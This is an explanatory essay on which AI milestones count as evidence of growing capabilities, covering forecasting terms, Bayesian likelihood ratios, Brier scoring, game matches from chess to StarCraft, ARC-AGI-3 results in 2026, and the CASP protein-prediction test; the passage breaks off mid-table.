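# Which milestones count as evidence that AI capabilities are still growing

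## What a milestone is meant to show

In discussions of artificial intelligence, a *milestone* is a specific achievement that people forecast or treat as a sign of progress. Beating the world chess champion was one for decades. Others are more ordinary. *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, includes running a bank's telephone service as well as human operators do, without annoying customers more. People name such achievements because there is no single measurement of whether AI capabilities (the tasks that AI systems can carry out, and how well) are still growing, and because people disagree about which impressive results count as evidence.

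Steve Newman described this pattern in *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Second Thoughts, 2023). Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Once people understand how the program works, they decide the test never required intelligence and look for another. Writing the milestone down beforehand is an attempt to break this cycle by getting the parties to agree on what they would count as evidence before they know the result.

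### The working vocabulary

The hard part of setting a milestone is usually the wording. *Operationalization* means turning a vague claim about AI into one that a stated observation can settle. Alan Turing supplied the classic example in 1950, when he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with whether a machine could pass for a human in typed conversation. The AI Forecasting Dictionary's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards*, a shared set of definitions for people who write forecasting questions, describes this work as slow and says that everyone does it separately.

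Newman wanted milestones that are easy to judge, track real economic impact, measure the thing of interest directly, and can't be reached by a trick. He found that these criteria conflict, so a milestone usually falls short on at least one. For example, the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can resolve becomes a poor measure as AI systems improve. People use the systems to clear the requests they can handle, so the requests still open are always ones that AI can't resolve.

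*Resolution* means deciding whether a forecast event happened, using criteria written beforehand. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One panellist answered that no system would reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret. Scores at the time were 50 to 60%. This forecast would be easy to resolve because it specifies a test, a score and a deadline, so one can look up the best score when the two years end.

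A *spurious resolution* is a case where a milestone's wording is met but the intended achievement is not, or the reverse. For example, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of near-nonsense from a simple program called Racter, would have met the milestone "first published book written by a computer" in 1984. The reverse happens when AI methods are good enough to play some board game at a superhuman level but nobody has built a program to do it.

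A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems over time. It reaches *saturation* when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the emblematic recent case.

A flat line at the top of a chart is ambiguous. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the leaders are bunched well below that ceiling, the paper calls it stagnation, and a new kind of model may still spread the scores out again. The paper rates 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, using an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models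 with the expected noise. These ratings depend heavily on how the noise is estimated. When the researchers gave the number of test questions its full statistical weight in that estimate, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, though the ranking hardly changed. The index also measures only how tightly the leaders bunch, not how close they are to the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnant.

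### How far an event should move belief

One hypothesis is that capabilities are still growing, with new AI systems acquiring abilities that their predecessors lacked. A rival hypothesis is that progress is stalling, and new products mostly repackage what older systems could do. An observation is evidence for growth to the extent that it is more probable under the first hypothesis than under the second. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the observation's probability under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. Philosophers also call it a Bayes factor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats it as the means by which evidence distinguishes between two rival hypotheses.

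Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* explains that the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and that odds of $O$ correspond to a probability of $O/(1+O)$.

If continued growth in capabilities and stalling progress are considered equally likely at first, an event with a 90% probability under growth and 60% under stalling has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Seeing it raises the probability of growth from 50% to 1.5/2.5, or 60%. A less likely event, with a 30% probability under growth and 3% under stalling, has a ratio of 10 and raises the probability of growth from 50% to 10/11, or about 91%. The same arithmetic applies when the event does not happen.

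| Event | Probability if growing | Probability if stalling | Belief in growth if it happens | Belief in growth if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected event | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Long shot | 30% | 3% | about 91% | about 42% |

Reaching an expected milestone is weak evidence that capabilities are still growing, but missing one is much stronger evidence that they aren't. Missing an unlikely milestone barely counts against growth. Whether progress has stalled is therefore best tested by checking for milestones that should have been reached by now.

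It also follows that a big event can be weak evidence. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay on telling fast AI progress from slow, describes a slow scenario in which people still make fortunes from AI and the leading labs still use it to speed up their own work. If slow progress looks like that, record revenue at an AI company is likely whether progress is fast or slow, so seeing it should barely change our view of which is happening.

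Several weak events can together be strong evidence, because the likelihood ratios of independent observations multiply. Six events at 1.5 each give a combined ratio of about 11, slightly more than the single long shot. But AI milestones are seldom independent. When one new model passes six tests in the same week, the results are much closer to one observation than to six.

The conclusion also depends on the starting point. A sceptic who gave growth only a 10% chance and accepts the ratio of 10 in full ends at about 53%, while the person who began at even odds ends at 91%. They disagree about the conclusion despite agreeing about the evidence, which is common in arguments about AI and often goes unrecognised.

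The input probabilities are judgements, but a range is often enough. If the long shot's probability under stalling is between 3% and 10%, the ratio is between 10 and 3, and a belief that starts at even odds ends up between 91% and 75%. These figures divide belief between only two hypotheses. Capabilities might also grow quickly in mathematics and programming and hardly at all elsewhere, and anyone who takes that possibility seriously needs a third column of probabilities in the table.

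### Why the event should be named beforehand

The formula has no term for dates, and philosophers have long disputed whether a successful prediction deserves more credit than an equally good explanation of facts already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) collects the arguments. John Stuart Mill thought that fulfilled predictions impress mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes held that the timing adds nothing, because people who predict usually have independent grounds for their hypothesis, and the support comes from those grounds.

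The philosopher Patrick Maher offered a thought experiment against them. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all hundred results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone trusts the second person more about the hundredth toss, because getting 99 right by luck is so improbable that the person must have a reliable method. Marc Lange replied with a variant in which the tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads. In that case the second person's advantage almost disappears, because anyone can see the pattern.

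Keynes seems right in principle about AI milestones but of little help in practice. A person who could assign honest probabilities after the event would get the same ratio as one who assigned them before. But people who know the outcome can't easily recover what they would have expected, and, as Yudkowsky points out, they also know in hindsight which signs they should have noticed.

Picking the event afterwards weakens the evidence further. Suppose there are fifty possible feats, all independent and each as unlikely as the one above. If progress is stalling, the chance that at least one of them happens anyway is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. If capabilities are growing, it is practically certain. So the observation "some astonishing feat occurred this year" has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, and moves belief from 50% to 56%. The same feat, named alone in advance, would have moved it to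 91%. A full list that includes the failures recovers the lost information, because we would expect about fifteen of the fifty feats to happen if capabilities are growing, but only one or two if progress is stalling.

Naming a milestone in advance has a drawback. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, Dellsén (2025) argues that data are more likely to be manipulated or fabricated if someone predicted them than if a hypothesis was developed later to explain them. A milder version of this worry applies to AI even without fraud. Once a milestone is famous, companies can aim for it, and reaching it then partly reflects how much they wanted to.

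### Scoring the forecasters

People who state probabilities can be wrong by degrees, and the usual measure of how wrong is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gave 90% to the expected event and 30% to the long shot, and only the expected event happened, the squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the score is their average, 0.05. Answering 50% to everything always gives a score of 0.25.

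Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised the measure for rain forecasts. As Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, explained, forecasters were tempted to play the scoring system when they should have been reporting what they thought. His rule removes the temptation. Someone who really believes in a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming certainty. (Brier's own version counts rain and no-rain separately, so it runs from 0 to 2; the version above runs from 0 to 1.)

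The Brier score barely distinguishes between small probabilities. When an unlikely event fails to happen, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001, a difference too small to notice in an average. Yet lowering the event's probability under the stalling hypothesis from 3% to 1% would triple the likelihood ratio, from 10 to 30. A good Brier score over a few dozen ordinary questions is therefore only a modest reason to trust someone's numbers on rare events. Those numbers can also be hard to get. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting tournaments, told the Harvard Kennedy School that high-status forecasters have little incentive to give them, since they can at best tie and may well lose standing.

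### Wording, surprise and other tasks

When an AI system appears to reach a milestone, people tend to argue all at once about whether it met the milestone's wording, whether the result was surprising, and whether the result is evidence about other tasks. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

Whether the wording was met is a matter for whoever resolves the question, and Racter's book shows how little may hang on it.

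Surprise depends on what people expected, so one can check it only against recorded forecasts. A surprising event also isn't necessarily evidence of growth. Suppose an event had a 3% chance of happening whether capabilities were growing or stalling, because it depended on, for example, a rich company's arbitrary decision. It would surprise most people, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so it wouldn't favor either explanation.

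Most of the real disagreement is about other tasks. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, draws a comparison with dishwashers in Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* (2018). In his example, a viewer in the 1950s sees an advertisement for an automatic dishwasher, with dirty plates before and gleaming plates after, but doesn't know what the machine looks like. The viewer might picture a two-armed robot at the sink and conclude that it could also make the beds. The dishwasher does get glasses cleaner than a person can, but it is a box that sprays hot water. A human still has to pick up the greasy plates, which is the part that would be hardest for a robot.

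An AI can reach a milestone without the broader abilities the milestone was meant to show. Chess turned out to be rather like this, as search and some rules of thumb were enough to play it well. Newman made the same complaint about GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning that legal practice requires. Yudkowsky argues that we should expect such cases because nobody knows in advance which impressive feats can be achieved by a shortcut, and the feats AI achieves early will tend to be the ones that can.

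Chapman proposes answering the question by experiment, varying the program and the task to see where the success stops. Knowing what the developers built the system for also helps. Newman would count a new theorem or scientific discovery as a milestone only if it came from a general-purpose system, which rules out specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. This strict rule suits someone asking about general ability better than someone asking whether AI is still getting more useful to biologists.

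The kinds of evidence gathered so far differ mostly in which of these questions they help answer. Matches against human champions, such as those of AlphaGo at Go and later programs at StarCraft, have rules and a winner, so the wording of the milestone is seldom the weak point. In blind scientific tests, the entrants also cannot have seen the answers. Surveys of researchers, public forecasting questions and personal bets record what people expected, which makes it possible to judge how surprising a result is. Benchmarks provide a series of scores rather than a single event, so they show a rate of change until they saturate. Mathematicians fixed the wording of open mathematical problems long before any AI system attempted them, and decades of failed attempts are evidence of their difficulty. But a solution may use only familiar methods, and people disagree about how much it then shows.

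## Matches against human champions: chess, Go and StarCraft

Games were the first widely watched AI milestones, mostly because they are easy to judge. The rules determine who won, existing rankings show how strong the human opponent is, and the result is public. Chess was also seen as a test of intellect, so a win seemed to matter beyond the game.

Most of these rankings use *Elo*, a scale on which the gap between two players gives the expected result of a game. If one player is rated $D$ points above another, the stronger player's expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is

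$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Large gaps have to be estimated by adding up many small ones, because a grandmaster's win over a beginner is very little evidence of how far apart they are.

Games also give forecasters quick feedback. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made several forecasts about games, each tied to a date. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) explained that he kept to the short term so that he would find out within a reasonable time how reliable he was.

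### Chess

In a speech in November 1957, Herbert Simon presented a forecast he had made with his colleague Allen Newell. They expected a computer to be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also expected a computer to prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued in that time.

The chess forecast was well worded, because it specified a title and a deadline, but it was wrong. In 1967, when the ten years were up, MIT's Mac Hack played like an ordinary tournament amateur. A computer didn't beat the world champion in a match until thirty years after the deadline, and that win didn't strictly fulfill the forecast, because the title wasn't at stake.

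David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, met the same optimism in 1968. He bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Others joined the bet against him, bringing the total stake to £1,250. Levy's terms were easier to meet than Simon's and named an opponent who was willing to play. But they also made the milestone depend on one man and how he chose to play against computers. Levy steered towards slow positions, where a program's ability to calculate helped it little.

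Levy won the bet in 1978 by winning the deciding match against Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, though he lost one game and drew another. The bet's outcome didn't reflect that a program had beaten an international master under tournament conditions, which few people would have expected in 1968. In 1989 another program, Deep Thought, beat him 4–0.

Deep Thought's designers later built Deep Blue at IBM. The machine used special-purpose chips to examine about 200 million positions a second, and scored them with rules the team had tuned with grandmasters' help. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat it 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened in the second game. IBM denied it, declined another match and retired Deep Blue.

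Six games are too few to show which player is stronger. A player equal to Kasparov who drew half their games against him would win a six-game match about 39% of the time. The match was much better evidence that Deep Blue played at roughly Kasparov's level. Later programs removed the remaining doubt. In 2006, Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the reigning champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

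People had expected a chess win to mean far more than it did. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. If he had been right, a chess win would have been overwhelming evidence of general intelligence.

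Deep Blue could only play chess. Its victory was evidence that chips were getting faster and that programmers were getting better at writing chess programs, and of little else. Hofstadter said in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He had made a factual claim about what chess requires and dropped it when it turned out to be false, which is different from moving the goalposts.

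### Go

Attention then moved to Go, where a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. A program therefore can't search nearly as far ahead, and nobody had found a simple rule for telling who was winning. A few months after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, or even longer.

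By the 2010s, forecasters expected a shorter wait but still disagreed widely. Brundage collected several forecasts in a February 2016 post. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, had told *Wired* that a win was about a decade off. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and arrived at a date of 2015.

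Yamashita's forecast was the closest, but Brundage noted that progress slowed after 2011, so repeating the same method in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. News coverage nonetheless treated Coulom's estimate of a decade as the general view among experts. Nobody had properly surveyed them, so the common claim that AlphaGo came ten years early depends heavily on which expert one quotes.

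A team of 15 to 20 people at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo. It combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks, programs that learn from examples. One network proposed promising moves and the other estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on records of human games, then had it play itself. In October 2015 it won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion, who won two of their five faster, informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Before the match, Brundage had given AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning and put a 90% chance on the winner taking at least four of the five games.

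Before the Lee match, Brundage argued that people should give AlphaGo less credit because of the hardware, data and effort behind it. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, and he knew of no earlier Go program that had used nearly as much hardware. Adding hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional level. The smallest version was perhaps no better than the newest rival program. Brundage said he would be more impressed if DeepMind could train the system entirely through self-play, without human games.

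In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone, ran on a single machine, and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. This answered Brundage's objection about the hardware used during play and much of his objection about data, though training still took a great deal of computing power. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero played Stockfish, then the leading chess program, and won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

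### How far ahead of the trend

In a 2021 conversation about forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated the size of this jump, starting with stones, the traditional unit of Go handicaps. Programs had gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and extra computing power explained about one of those stones. By this count, AlphaGo reached professional strength roughly on schedule.

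The strength that came afterwards was harder to fit to the trend. Christiano redid the sum in Elo, using the earlier rate of about 200 points a year. DeepMind's best system stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. (He called the system AlphaZero, though the paper he cited describes AlphaGo Zero.)

| Step in Christiano's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| 3,200 Elo at 200 Elo a year | 16 years of progress |
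| Less the five years from 2012 to 2017 | 11 years ahead of trend |
| Less at least two years for more hardware during play | at most 9 years ahead |
| Allowing for ratings that self-play inflates | 7 to 9 years ahead |
| His best guess, all things considered | about 10 years ahead |

The correction for self-play is the hardest to estimate. By the Elo formula, a player who is 3,200 points behind should expect to score about one point in 100 million games, which nobody has measured directly. The 3,200-point gap comes from chaining results between programs, many of them versions of the same system. A new version can gain points by exploiting its predecessor's particular weaknesses without improving as much against other opponents. If self-play had inflated the gap by a quarter, the true gap would be 2,560 points and the lead, after the hardware correction, would be just under six years.

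The last row also doesn't follow from the ones above it. Christiano raised his estimate to ten years after making the corrections, but didn't list his reasons. About six to ten years seems a fair reading of his evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was arguing that AI progress can be abrupt, distrusted measuring Go programs' progress in handicap stones. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. Elo was the obvious measure, he said, and anyone who went back and used stones might have adjusted the measure in hindsight until the past looked predictable. He thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. He also doubted that earlier programs had reached the amateur rank people credited them with, except perhaps under narrow test conditions such as particular time limits.

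Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant only a fixed number of Elo points (DeepMind's conversion was 230), and that the graph of earlier Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. Yudkowsky accepted the point about stones. Moving to Elo raised Christiano's estimate of the jump from about five years to about ten. Someone choosing a measure to make past progress look smooth would have kept the first one. Yudkowsky's doubt about the 2012 baseline is harder to dismiss, because if the old programs were weaker than their rank suggested, the true jump was even bigger.

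Christiano and Yudkowsky drew different lessons even when they agreed on the numbers. Christiano thought a large jump was possible in Go because few people had worked on it, and he complained that Yudkowsky had no short-term predictions about where the next jump would come. Yudkowsky had no strong opinion about whether the same methods had caused a jump in chess, and couldn't recall anyone saying they had.

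The win against a top human that everyone had been watching for came only slightly earlier than expected. The surprise was how far the programs improved beyond that level in the following eighteen months, and nobody had set a milestone for that. A match against a champion shows when a program passes the human level but gives very little indication of how fast it is improving at that point.

### StarCraft II

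StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Neither can see what the other is doing without sending units to look, and a player may have to control dozens of units at once. DeepMind chose it as the next challenge after Go partly for these reasons.

DeepMind's StarCraft system, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. DeepMind then set up a league of AI players that trained by playing one another. The main players trained to beat everyone, while others, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main players, which then had to learn to defend themselves. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in a game like StarCraft, where one strategy beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. The league kept old strategies in play so that the main players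 wouldn't lose the ability to counter them.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch ("TLO") and Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa"), 5–0 each. Critics objected that it had unfair advantages. The version that played these matches received information about everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. It averaged fewer actions per minute than MaNa, but in battles it could produce short bursts of precise commands that no human could match. MaNa won a later live game against a version that had to use a camera.

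DeepMind tightened the limits on AlphaStar for the second test, restricting it to a camera-like view and at most 22 actions in any five seconds. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league on the game's public ladder, with all three playable races, and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. A few dozen people might still have been better, including Joona Sotala ("Serral"), the 2018 world champion. He played AlphaStar at an exhibition in November 2019. AlphaStar won some of those games, but the conditions put Serral at a heavy disadvantage.

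The milestone from the 2016 expert survey was harder to judge than the ladder ranking. It required a system to beat "the best human Starcraft 2 players" at least half of the time, "given a video of the screen". In early 2023, a researcher checking the survey's forecasts against events scored the milestone as met, then changed it to unmet after readers objected.

He changed his mind because of the phrase "the best human players". If it means top professionals in general, there was a good case that AlphaStar had met the milestone, since it had beaten professionals well over half of the time. He decided that the phrase should mean the very best players. By his account, AlphaStar had won two out of three games against Serral, and only with heavy restrictions on Serral.

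The researcher read the video requirement as a limit on what the system may use during play, so training on other data would be allowed. AlphaStar fails the requirement even on this reading, because it received a list of units and their positions directly from the game's software instead of having to recognise them in images.

One reader still thought either ruling was reasonable. Survey respondents were asked when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that a well-resourced lab could achieve it within a year if it chose to try. An image-recognition system could probably have turned the screen into the list that AlphaStar needed. DeepMind had also slowed AlphaStar down, because it is uninteresting for a computer to win by clicking faster than a person, but the survey's wording set no limit on speed. An unrestricted version might well have beaten anyone.

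It seems that nobody demonstrated the milestone, though it was probably feasible. The survey asked about feasibility, so anyone scoring it has to guess the result of an experiment that DeepMind had no reason to run. The dispute matters less to the question of whether AI was improving, because deep learning had hardly featured in StarCraft tournaments before 2017 and produced a Grandmaster in 2019.

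### Brundage's forecasts

Brundage attached probabilities to his game forecasts and then scored their accuracy. Many of his 2017 forecasts concerned Atari, a set of up to 57 old video games used to test learning systems. On the scoring scale for these games, 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional game tester. Researchers trained a separate copy of the same system on each game, so a high score didn't mean that one trained system could play them all.

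| Forecast for the end of 2017, unless stated | Probability | Brundage's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | True |
| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True |
| Reaching an earlier Atari system's score with 5% of its data | 70% | True |
| Over 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False |
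| Over 120% on Labyrinth, a set of 3D tasks | 60% | True |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True |
| One of the top three StarCraft tournament programs uses deep learning | 60% | False |
| AI beats a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018 | 50% | Too soon to say |

Brundage gave himself a Brier score of 0.22 for his forecasts, a few of which were about other subjects. That is slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% to everything. His calculation includes one forecast he had said he would leave out, and without it the score is 0.21.

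Brundage himself qualified the Atari rulings. Ape-X reached a median score of 434%, which made his first two forecasts true, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best result he knew of with comparable resources was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist he consulted, said that all three score forecasts would fail in a comparison at equal computing power. Marking them false would raise the Brier score to 0.30, worse than answering 50% every time. Brundage had not mentioned computing power in the forecasts, so "true" was the correct ruling. But the same results could support either the view that AI did as well as expected or the view that it did worse than expected and researchers used more computing power.

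He was stricter with himself about StarCraft, where he had predicted that a program using deep learning would finish in the top three and one came fourth. In all his misses, he had expected too much progress. He pointed out that this was partly built in, because a forecast such as "over 120%" can only be wrong if progress is slower than predicted. His extrapolations of trends did well, and his worst forecasts came from trusting a few optimistic experts or from a sense that a research area was fashionable. His forecast for Montezuma's Revenge fits this pattern, but it was off by less than a year, as systems from OpenAI and Uber passed his threshold in the autumn of 2018.

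The remaining forecast, which Brundage made in January 2017, was about a match against a professional StarCraft player. He said then that he didn't know the best measure, because such a match could take place in many ways. AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018, within his deadline, but DeepMind kept the results private until 24 January 2019, so anyone scoring the forecast from public information on New Year's Day would have marked it false. The forecast set no conditions on cameras or clicking speed, so criticisms of the December games on those grounds don't affect it.

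### Games the system has never seen

AlphaGo and AlphaStar each practised a single game an enormous amount. People pick up a new game in minutes, so a natural successor to the champion match is a test on a game the system hasn't practised. In early 2025 one sceptic about language models listed playing games like Pokémon competently, without any training for it, among the things he expected AI not to manage by the end of the year. He put his chance of being right at 76%. A related forecasting question allowed a system to train on any number of video games but then required it to play one from a new genre. The market probability of success was about 30%.

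Both versions are hard to judge. Language models are trained on the many Pokémon guides online, so the game isn't really unfamiliar to them. If a system has trained on a wide range of games, there may be no new genre left to test it on, and one forecaster pointed out that someone might have to invent one.

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The foundation runs a series of reasoning tests devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, and this one consists of invented, turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize keeps some of them hidden so that nobody can memorise them, though a company can still train its models on similar games of its own.

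The first results were dismal. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By December several systems were near or at the maximum:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard or baseline setup | With added memory or agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | below 1% | – |
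| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The August figures come from NVIDIA (2026), which built the agent software around Opus 5. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

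The gap between the two columns comes mostly from how the setups handle memory. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The alternative setup keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it grows too long. OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after its previous model did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

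Both columns are useful. The standard setup is the same for every company's model, so it is the better guide to which model is ahead. The higher figure is more relevant to whether AI can learn an unfamiliar game, because people remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and it would be strange to test them without that memory.

Some of the rise since the spring must therefore come from better setups, but not all of it can. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup in September, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%. The quality of play also improved. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra finished the games and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it working out each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the position. Under the standard setup, the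 test cost about $26,000 when the model reasoned longer, compared with $48,000 at medium effort, because it planned better and made fewer moves.

Small teams came close with far fewer resources. ARC Prize also ran a competition in which entries had to work offline on limited hardware. One entry, which Frieder (2026) described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open Chinese model on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its AI agents tested guesses about the rules a few moves at a time and recorded in files which guesses held up and which failed. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, so anything it learned about them came from playing. He attributed the score to many small design choices rather than a single breakthrough. The competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

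GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence about other tasks than the Go and StarCraft matches were. AlphaStar's skill came from practice at StarCraft and was useless for anything else. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, and ARC-AGI-3 tests how well it handles rules it has to discover. The games are still small, turn-based and winnable, and a person can solve them without specialist knowledge, so they are weaker evidence about work where goals are vague and feedback takes months.

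AI took forty years to reach Simon's chess milestone, while ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months under the more generous setup. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a player to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

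## A blind scientific test: protein structure prediction

A scientific prediction has to be compared with a measurement, whereas the rules of a game settle who won. Developers who have already seen the measurement can make a program look far better than it is. Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins have guarded against this since 1994 by testing programs on structures that nobody has published yet. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became well known through its results in this test.

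### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. A typical chain has several hundred of them and folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Laboratories can cheaply work out the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA. Measuring the shape takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, by the economists Hill and Stein (2026). Biologists know the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins but have measured the shapes of fewer than 0.1%.

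Protein structure prediction means working out a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence without doing an experiment. Trying every possible shape would take too long. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal calculated in 1969 that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Checking 10¹³ of them a second would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A search would also need a way to recognise the right shape, and Mohnen and Gans (2026) point out in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* that no scoring formula could reliably tell it from the many wrong ones that looked almost as plausible.

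### How CASP works

Nielsen (2023) recalls in *How is AI impacting science?* that researchers at Johns Hopkins University claimed in the 1990s to have largely solved protein structure prediction. Progress stayed slow for another two decades. Developers can easily make such claims when they choose their own examples.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, takes that choice away from them. It runs every two years and anyone can enter. CASP (2026) describes how the latest round worked:

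1. Laboratories that are about to finish measuring a structure tell the organisers. CASP requires them to keep the data out of papers, talks and public databases until the prediction phase is over.
2. The organisers publish the amino acid sequence.
3. Teams submit their predicted shapes.
4. The laboratories hand over the measured positions of the atoms.
5. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. Assessors can't compete in the parts of the test that they judge.
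6. Teams describe their methods in writing, and everyone meets to discuss the results. A team that doesn't submit a description can't give a talk.

The main score for single proteins is the Global Distance Test. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as they can, then count how many amino acids land near their true positions. They do this for four distances: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

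$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_1$ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of the right place, and so on. Three made-up predictions for a protein of 100 amino acids show how it works:

| Prediction | Within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å | Within 8 Å | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
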